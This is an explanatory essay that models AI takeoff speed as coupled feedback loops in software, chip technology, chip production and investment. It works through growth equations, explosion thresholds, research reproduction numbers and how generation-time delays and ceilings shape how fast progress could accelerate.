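# AI takeoff speed as a system of coupled feedback loops

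## What takeoff speed means and why one threshold does not settle it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at most intellectual work to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is the pace of that change, both in the AI systems and in the world around them. The pace matters mainly because safety research and society's ability to respond have to keep up with it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that very rapid progress would likely outrun both, and would widen a developer's lead over a rival only a few months behind.

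Writers on the subject define takeoff speed in several ways. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group, lists these definitions alongside an economic test from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. By that test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could still be over in a few years, so Christiano's "slow" may well be Bostrom's "moderate". According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the forecaster Tom Davidson measures the time between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

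Different measures of takeoff speed can give different results for the same event. A laboratory might have a system far beyond human ability while regulation and construction times keep the economy growing at its usual rate.

### The single-threshold picture

Good (1965) introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

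If that is right, a forecaster needs only the date when AI becomes able to do the design work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers treat the full automation of AI research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably", because they establish that each machine can build a better one but not how much better. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the successor builds one that is 5 points better than itself, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, as Good required, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

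The date is also hard to determine. Ord lists cases in which AI has already helped improve AI: a better method for training neural networks in 2016, a faster way of multiplying matrices in 2022, and since then much of the code for new systems. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish when AI could match human researchers at equal cost from when companies hand the work over, which may come later because of slow adoption or regulation.

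### The case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano made another argument against the single threshold. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to work out. That system would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast as its successor could bring. The successor would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing quickly. In this sense, a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger effect on the world earlier, before superintelligence exists.

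The pattern has some historical support. AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one test to the past and found only two periods, both before 3000 BC, when world output seems to have doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long.

Humans are an obvious counterexample to smooth progress, because their brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains but their effect on the planet differs enormously. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be, and that a quantity tends to rise smoothly when people deliberately work to raise it.

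Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, responded to the essay passage by passage in a transcribed debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that precursors will exist but denied that they need have comparable effects. One hour before the first nuclear reactor, its precursor was almost critical but produced no useful power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in Go performance. He also argued that intermediate systems might not raise economic output much, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes most of the time. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly.

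The two positions are less absolute than their labels suggest. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay. *Lossy self-improvement*, a more recent essay in the gradualist line, accepts that self-improvement is real but not that it leads to a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky's most useful complaint was about method. In his view, Christiano was assuming a particular curve from inputs to outputs without writing it down. Examples from Go or nuclear physics cannot establish that curve, since each side can find examples that support its position. Both sides need to state how much one round of improvement adds to the next.

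### A growth equation for research

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe research in general. It rests on the notion of elasticity: the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.6% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.6. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the Jones equation is

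Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. For AI software, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability, so A doubles when new methods halve that computing power. Ȧ, read "A-dot", is the rate at which A increases, and L is the amount of research labour.

The exponents are elasticities. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers achieve only twice as much. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

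Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. Human research has roughly followed this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort.

Full automation changes what L is. Once AI systems do all the research, the supply of labour depends on how many chips they run on and how efficiently they use them:

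L = C · A

where C is the computing power devoted to research. The product of physical computing power and algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

Ȧ = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes C^λ · A^(λ−β). Now hold the stock of chips fixed. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates with no further help from outside. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, progress continues but keeps slowing down. Whenever A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

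The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β, the return to research, is above or below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does.) Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes the ratio as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If λ = 1, doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency twice when β = 0.5, but brings only half a doubling, an improvement of about 41%, when β = 2. Researchers can try to measure r, since Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

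The table applies the formula to three cases, all with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes twelve months.

| Time taken, in months | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 372 |

All three cases begin with the complete automation of AI research, and in each the first doubling takes one year. In the left-hand column, each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so five doublings take under three years. In the right-hand column, each takes twice as long as the one before, so five doublings take thirty-one years. A forecaster who knew the exact date of full automation would still not know which column applied.

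If the left-hand column continued without end, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Economists call this singular growth, and modellers take it as a sign that the equation must stop describing the world before then. Growth can still accelerate for a limited period. Forethought gives the example of the human population, which was about 200 million in the year 0 and whose successive doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The doublings sped up because more people also meant more inventors of ways to feed people.

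Automation can still matter when the return is below 1. Suppose that efficiency doubles every twelve months under human researchers, that automation multiplies the research effort by ten overnight, and that λ = 1 and β = 2. Progress at first runs ten times as fast, then slows with every gain. Even so, efficiency rises tenfold in the roughly sixteen months before the growth rate is back to its level before automation. At the old pace, it would have risen by a factor of about two and a half. Someone living through those months might reasonably call them a takeoff, even though growth was slowing the whole time.

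The substitution L = C · A treats human labour as negligible and assumes that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to run an AI researcher as much as the computing power needed to train one. It also assumes that AI workers grow in number but not in quality, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to make itself more intelligent. However, the exponents may not stay constant. If research also needs an input that does not grow with A, such as human judgement or computing power for experiments, extra AI labour contributes less and less, and a loop that starts above the threshold can fall below it.

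### Several loops, and what to ask of each

So far the stock of chips has stayed fixed, which isolates a single feedback loop, a chain in which better AI improves something that in turn makes AI better. But AI can also help raise C. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the software loop from two loops that run through hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues add a loop that runs through money.

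| Loop | What better AI improves | How the gain returns to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Better AI on the same chips |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and chip-making processes | More computing power per factory or dollar |
| Chip production | The building and running of chip factories and power supply, with robots | More chips |
| Investment and the wider economy | Revenue, capital and total output | Money for more chips, data and research |

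The last loop works within companies and across whole economies. An AI company whose products improve earns more and can buy more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues think is plainly happening already. If AI raises the output of whole economies, national investment can pay for more chips in the same way.

A weak software loop does not rule out a takeoff, because the loops feed one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which the loops together accelerate, and it can hold even when no single loop would accelerate alone. Five questions apply to each loop.

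The feedback loops differ in what AI must automate. For the software loop, it is the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies. For the chip technology loop, it is the research done at firms such as the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Chip production also involves mining, transport and construction, so AI cannot automate it until there are capable robots.

The strength of the software loop is r. For the other loops, it is a comparable figure for how much more computing power or money each addition to the input produces.

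A loop's generation time is how long a gain takes to feed back. The Jones equation assumes that every gain feeds back immediately, but in practice someone has to train a new model before it can do research, and build a new chip factory before it can make chips.

A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits output no matter how abundant the other inputs become. Computing power for experiments may be the bottleneck in software research, and electricity or raw materials may be the bottleneck in chip production.

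Every loop has a ceiling beyond which it can produce no further improvement. Forethought describes accelerating growth as always one part of an S-shaped curve, in which returns diminish near the limit, r falls below 1, and growth slows and then stops. The distance to the ceiling determines how much progress a loop can deliver and how long it can keep accelerating.

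## How the strengths of several loops combine

A software loop too weak to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips may still accelerate if chips improve too. Davidson and colleagues derived a condition for this that covers any number of technologies that help each other. They call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising.

### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest case has two technologies: software, S, and hardware, H, the computing power that a dollar buys.

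growth rate of S = S^(−βS) · H^(φS)

growth rate of H = H^(−βH) · S^(φH)

As in the Jones equation, β measures how quickly progress becomes harder. With βS = 0.5, making software 1% better lowers its growth rate by 0.5%. If software also helps with its own research, βS is net of that help. The new exponents, φS and φH (phi), measure how much each technology helps research on the other.

When βS = 0.5, βH = 0.4 and φS = φH = 0.5, neither software nor hardware can accelerate alone. If hardware is held fixed, each doubling of software takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and if software is held fixed, each doubling of hardware takes 1.32 times as long.

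Now let both of them improve, and suppose that hardware becomes 1% better than it would otherwise have been. Software research speeds up, and software pulls ahead of its old path until the extra difficulty cancels the extra help. This happens when software is φS/βS = 1% ahead. Better software then helps hardware research in the same way, and hardware ends up φH/βH = 1.25% ahead. The original 1% has come back as 1.25%, and the next time round it comes back as about 1.56%. Growth explodes when one trip around the loop returns more than went in:

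(φS/βS) · (φH/βH) > 1, which is the same as βS·βH < φS·φH

In the example, 0.20 is less than 0.25, so the pair accelerates. If βH were 0.6, the left side would be 0.30, each 1% would come back as 0.83%, and progress would slow down. The loop also requires both links. If software does nothing for hardware research, φH is zero and there is no loop, however much hardware helps software.

With more than two technologies there are many loops to trace, so Davidson and colleagues put all the elasticities into an interaction matrix. For the example, it looks like this:

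| Effect on | of 1% better software | of 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software improvement per year | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Hardware improvement per year | +0.5% | +0.6% |

The diagonal entries are 1−βS and 1−βH because the table shows the absolute amount of improvement, while the equations above give the growth rate, which is that amount divided by the level.

Suppose software becomes 1% better and hardware 1.105% better. According to the table, yearly software improvement then rises by 1.05% and yearly hardware improvement by 1.16%, each 1.05 times the increase in that technology's level. Because yearly improvement has risen by a larger percentage than the level, both growth rates have gone up. A set of increases that the matrix scales without changing their proportions is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor, here 1.05, is its eigenvalue. Davidson and colleagues show that growth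 explodes if the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1, however many technologies it covers.

### How automation creates new links

As long as people do all the research, some of these links barely exist. A better algorithm, for example, does not add engineers to a chip company. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, starts with an economy that has only one feedback loop, in which output pays for capital, which produces more output. Returns to capital diminish, so this loop cannot cause explosive growth.

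Automation changes what research effort consists of. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in a sector, the model combines the two kinds of labour as

effort = (AI labour)^f · (human labour)^(1−f)

When AI labour increases by 1%, effort increases by f%. At f = 0, AI labour has no effect on effort. At f = 0.1, ten times as much AI labour raises effort by 26%.

AI labour depends on the quality of the software, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how much is spent on chips. An increase in any of these benefits every sector where AI does some of the work. Better software and better chips each speed up research on both software and chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. Their economic feedback loop is the investment loop at the scale of the whole economy.

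### The calibrated condition

With numbers for the strength of each link, the condition for explosive growth becomes

fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

Here fS is the share of tasks that AI does in software research, fH the share in hardware research, fA the share in research on all other technology, and fY the share in producing goods and services.

The formula comes from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in AI labour. The increase raises effort in software research by fS%. Multiplying this by the return to research gives the eventual improvement in software, which adds the same percentage to AI labour. The other sectors also contribute. If the contributions from all sectors total more than 1%, the initial increase has produced a larger one. Davidson and colleagues also express this condition in terms of money: each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

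The software coefficient is 1 because the estimated return to software research is about 1. The estimated return to hardware research is about 5, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Automating a given share of hardware research therefore counts five times as much as automating the same share of software research.

The coefficient for other research is low because ideas have become harder to find much faster in the rest of the economy. It would be even lower without investment, because a general improvement in technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. If labour earns about 60% of income, a coefficient of 0.53 corresponds to a return to research of only about 0.32.

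The coefficient for production is 1 because AI labour raises output directly, without research in between. If AI labour increases by 1%, the labour used in production increases by fY%. Once capital has grown by the same percentage, output is also fY% higher, which is enough to buy fY% more chips.

Suppose AI does half of software research, a tenth of hardware research, and a twentieth of everything else. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.05, or about 1.08, which is above the threshold of 1, so growth becomes explosive. Automating a tenth of hardware research adds 0.5 to the sum, as much as automating half of software research. Without it, the sum would be only 0.58.

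| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research equally | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |

The last row bears directly on a software intelligence explosion. On these estimates, a fully automated software loop lies almost exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down, so that even slight help from the other loops would tip it over. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives hardware research about ten times the effect of final production, but the ratio in the formula is five.)

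Feedback also amplifies gains below the threshold. If each 1% gain returns another 0.5%, which returns 0.25%, and so on, the total gain is 2%. If each 1% gain returns 0.9% instead, the total is 10%. Strengthening the feedback therefore adds far more to growth near the threshold than well below it. In the calibrated model, automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles the long-run growth rate of output, and automating 13% makes growth explode.

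A threshold of 13% sounds very low, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on simplifying assumptions, the most important of which concerns how AI and human labour combine. With f = 0.13, a thousand times as much AI labour makes effort about 2.5 times as large, a million times as much makes it six times as large, and effort can keep growing without limit. If tasks that only people can do delay the rest, additional AI labour will achieve less and less. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode in that case, provided AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

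The result also depends on the coefficients. If the hardware coefficient were 2.5, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 20%. If the software coefficient were 0.5, full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere would give a sum of 0.83, and growth would not explode.

### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple way to combine the strengths of the feedback loops around an AI company. They draw an arrow from each input to what it helps produce and give each arrow an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of separate loops.

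In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. One is direct, since past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. The other runs through AI capabilities: more efficient algorithms give more capable AI, which finds more improvements. With computing power and human labour fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (efficiency → capabilities) × (capabilities → improvements) > 1

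Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 1%, and a 1% gain in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.6%. The total is 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.8, so progress slows down. Because the two elasticities multiply, a low value for either one weakens the whole loop. If capable AI systems produce good research ideas but the company lacks the computing power to test them, the last elasticity (0.6 here) falls, and making the systems more capable does not raise it.

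With the investment loop added, chips and data accumulate as well as better algorithms, so the condition is again that the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a sum of three parts, which the same example can illustrate:

- The loop through algorithms contributes 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The division accounts for the direct effect.
- Revenue pays for computing power and data to train better models. If 1% more capability brings 0.2% more revenue, 1% more training compute raises capabilities by 1%, and data adds nothing, this contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
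- Revenue also pays for computing power to run experiments and AI researchers. If 1% more of this computing power yields 0.4% more improvements, the contribution is 1 × 0.2 × 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.1.

The total is 1.05. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how sales can push a company over the threshold when its algorithm loop is too weak to do so alone. If the second part exceeded 1 by itself, capabilities would accelerate even without algorithmic progress, because revenue from better AI would pay for ever larger training runs.

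The formula assumes that stocks of chips and data grow in proportion to the money available. It also requires five elasticities that the basic model did not, including the effect of capabilities on revenue.

Only the arrows that form part of a loop count towards the total, so algorithmic progress could accelerate with little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. If computing power is held fixed, the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate does not depend on broad capabilities. An AI system might keep improving at optimising code while remaining mediocre at most paid work. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the benefit they get from each gain in efficiency must not shrink too quickly.

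### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to measure how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for gains in AI research ability:

R = χ·a/σ

The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ (chi) is how much of this potential reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

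For a fully automated software loop with no losses, a = λ and σ = β, so R equals the return to research r. The fraction χ depends on more than the degree of automation. It can be high at a company where many people are still involved, if they test and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, and it is low for a fully autonomous system if most of the system's output fails evaluation.

In the basic version of this model, the speed of progress is separate from whether progress amplifies itself. Adding researchers or money brings improvements sooner but also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and it leaves the ratio R unchanged. A steep rise in benchmark scores therefore does not prove that R is above 1, and R can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

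In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, capability runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current research approach, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Without feedback, reaching AGI takes 24 years, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. The fraction χ starts at one half and rises with capability, while research becomes harder near the limit. R therefore rises at first and then falls.

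| Gain a | R today | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With a = 0.5, R never comes close to 1, yet ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a = 3, R exceeds 1 only slightly and drops below it again well before AGI, but the time from AGI to ASI shrinks from 72 years to 12. Checking only whether R crosses 1 would miss most of the difference between the first three rows. Burtsev presents the scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain or the hardening rate well enough to choose among them.

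### Firms that accelerate only as a group

AI companies also learn from one another by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff, and using the same tools. Burtsev models this with a matrix like the one for software and hardware, in which each entry gives the effect of one firm's improvements on another firm's research. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the whole group.

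Suppose that when any of three firms improves by 1%, its own research returns a further 0.6%, so none of them could accelerate alone. If each firm also gains 0.25% from a 1% improvement at each of the other two, then when all three improve by 1%, every firm gets back 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1%, and the group is self-amplifying.

Burtsev compares a few such networks. In one, closed laboratories share little, and the leading firm is exactly at R = 1. In an open network, every firm has an R below 1, but the firms learn a great deal from each other. The open network puts in 20% less research effort than the closed one, yet takes 2.8 years to go from AGI to ASI instead of 6.1. A third network, of competing international blocs, puts in 20% more effort than the closed one and reaches AGI first, but then takes 4.4 years to reach ASI.

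Burtsev chose these effort levels and transfer strengths for illustration, so the ranking could change with other values. These choices do not affect the general result that a company could correctly measure its own R at 0.6 while the industry as a whole was accelerating. To detect that acceleration, measurements inside individual laboratories would have to include what each one learns from the others.

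### From a condition to a date

If AI automates only software and hardware research, the calibrated threshold is the line fS + 5·fH = 1, where fS and fH are the fractions of software and hardware research that AI does. AI could reach it by doing 20% of hardware research and no software research, 10% of hardware research and 50% of software research, or all software research and no hardware research. With four sectors, the line becomes a surface in four dimensions. Its position depends on the returns to research, which are also uncertain. AI could cross the surface at many different points, so no single ability marks the crossing.

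The condition also contains no unit of time, so Davidson and colleagues estimated dates by running simulations with growth rates calibrated to recent trends in AI.

| Automation | Sum in the condition | Years to "singularity" |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

The third scenario has a lower sum than the second but gets there sooner, probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. A loop that runs mainly through software therefore starts at a high speed.

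In their simulations, Davidson and colleagues introduce automation as a sudden shock, include no bottlenecks, and date the singularity to when growth passes 200% a year. In practice, AI would probably take over tasks gradually. This would delay the early acceleration, but the acceleration would strengthen later as AI took over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues call their result "a statement about possibility". They expect the outcome to depend on tasks that are hard to automate, physical limits on building computing power, and how fast AI takes over new tasks. They also note that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to diverge.

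The software and hardware example from the beginning of this section shows how slow that can be. Once the two technologies settle into a steady pattern, each doubling of software takes about 4% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, software has to double eighteen times before a doubling takes six months, and the model reaches infinity after about 26 years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a software loop in which λ exceeds β by 0.39. In that loop, the growth rate rises tenfold within about 8.5 doublings, compared with about 60 in the two-technology example. If the first doubling also took a year, the loop would reach infinity after about four years.

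All these calculations, like the Jones equation, assume that every gain feeds back immediately, but Ord finds that singular growth is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Research may also be hard to split among ever more AI workers. According to Epoch AI's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, this limit could postpone a singularity even after AI does all the research.

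## How long each loop takes and how far it can run

The growth equations so far assume that every gain feeds back into research at once, but in practice each trip around a loop takes time. Ord compares such a loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Listeners hardly notice steps that short, and a continuous equation describes the rising volume well enough. In AI development one step can last months or years, and a continuous equation can then be badly inaccurate.

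### Growth in rounds

Let Aₙ be the level of technology after n trips around the loop. If f(A) is the gain that technology at level A makes possible, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose the gain is the square of the current level, and A starts at 1. If A grows continuously at this rate, with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If growth instead happens in rounds of one year each, A goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. In this case A is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each one adds a finite amount.

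The result changes if the rounds get shorter. With Tₙ as the generation time of round n, Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

ΣTₙ converges, and ΣΔAₙ diverges

Here ΔAₙ is the gain in round n. The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord names this condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many ever shorter stretches. The second condition means that the sum of the gains eventually exceeds any limit. Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing the other.

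Ord gives two examples. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Despite these enormous gains, there is no singularity, because the total time grows without limit. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01, which is only very slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in a finite time.

With time in years and A starting at 1, the process that never reaches infinity grows to a 620-digit number in about two years. By then the other process has only reached 3.1, though it goes to infinity after about a hundred years. Ord's theorem is about what happens in the limit, so it settles whether a model's date for infinity can be taken seriously but is a poor guide to growth over the next decade.

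### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of an intelligence explosion in 1985, which Ord uses to show how generation time matters. In the model, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then AI researchers take over, running on the chips they improve. Their first doubling still takes two years, but they then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 4, so computing speed reaches infinity four years after they take over.

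If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to switch to a new chip, the first four doublings still go as before. After 3.75 years, chips are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months, which is a sixteenfold increase every year. Chips are 32 times as fast as at the start after 4 years, 512 times after 5 years and 8,192 times after 6 years. This growth is very fast but only exponential, because speed rises by the same factor each year.

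Solomonoff's model is generous even with the floor. In effect it sets β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find.

The floor produces exponential growth here only because each round brings exactly one doubling. If the gain per round also increases, growth keeps accelerating even with a fixed floor. Ord therefore distinguishes generation time from doubling time. In a loop that always takes three months but achieves more each time, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without A ever reaching infinity.

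### What a delay does to a forecast

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* assumes that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that λ exceeds β by 0.39. From these values, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the continuous equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

To see the effect of a delay, suppose the AI systems available at the start of a round do all of that round's research, and their successors all start work when it ends. With β close to 1, the percentage gain in each round is then roughly proportional to A^0.39. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting level. In every column, growth starts at a pace of one doubling per 4.5 months.

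| Months | No acceleration | Six-month rounds | Three-month rounds | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| 18 | 16 | 35 | 82 | infinite |
| 24 | 40 | 250 | 2,400 | – |
| 30 | 100 | 3,600 | 1.1 million | – |
| 36 | 260 | 130,000 | 120 billion | – |

A three-month delay in the loop removes the singularity and postpones the fastest growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* forecasts that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With three-month rounds, the number of doublings per round takes about two and a half years to grow tenfold, so a forecast based on the continuous equation would be about a year too early.

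Growth is still explosive despite the delay. After three years, the three-month column is hundreds of millions of times higher than the column without acceleration, and even with six-month rounds the result is about 500 times higher. These figures depend on the return to research, which nobody has measured precisely, and they leave out every bottleneck except the delay.

Li and colleagues model research labour as depending on the efficiency reached some fixed time earlier. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, keeps efficiency finite on every date, whatever the return to research. With a three-month delay and a return of about 1.39, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so the number of times efficiency doubles per year grows exponentially. The proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so it does not cover a system in which some improvements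 help research immediately.

Progress can also be dangerously fast without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, and the growth curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Most of the problems of a fast takeoff would still arise.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an agent good at research, and if the underlying model stays the same, this loop probably runs out of improvements quickly. Better methods for the main training run take months to pay off, and a successor to the lithography machines that print today's best chips could take decades. AI may shorten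 all of these times considerably, but each probably has some minimum.

If so, and if each round improves A by a similar percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

1. People do the research, and growth is exponential at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again, now at machine speed.
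4. The technology approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

Suppose each round improves efficiency by 50%, and automation cuts the length of a round from a year to a month. Efficiency then grows about 130-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, even though each round achieves no more than before. Growth keeps accelerating only as long as the rounds keep getting shorter.

Someone living through the second phase could not tell from the growth rate what would come next. Ord considers a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The measure could be heading for a singularity, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, growth would accelerate for ever without the measure reaching infinity at any date. The rate could also level off at machine speed. The outcome depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, including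 at levels that no one has yet observed. Ord still counts a measured return above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also looking at how the return is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

Even telling acceleration from steady growth takes time. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement when it arrives, knows the initial pace, and wants at most a 5% chance of error either way. Improvements arrive at random intervals, and the return is the same as before. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, their formula implies that the observer needs about 130 of them, which leaves about 60% of the expected time to infinity. If each one doubles capability, the observer needs eight or nine, which leaves only about a tenth of the time. Real observers know much less. In the table above, the columns differ by only about a quarter after six months,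 well within the error of most measurements of AI progress.

### Delays and ceilings compared

Forethought has estimated the delay and the ceiling for each of the three technical loops. It gives the ceilings in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute.

| Loop | Main delays | Room for improvement | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model; much less for improvements made after training | 12 | 12 |
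| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories; many months to print a stock of new chips | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 5 with energy captured on Earth | 23 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | Not estimated | 9 more | 32 |

The delay for chip technology is longer than the time it takes to make the first improved chip, because one batch adds little to the computing power already in use. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that printing as many chips as already existed would take about a year, since Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months. A developer could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner by giving that run a bigger share of them.

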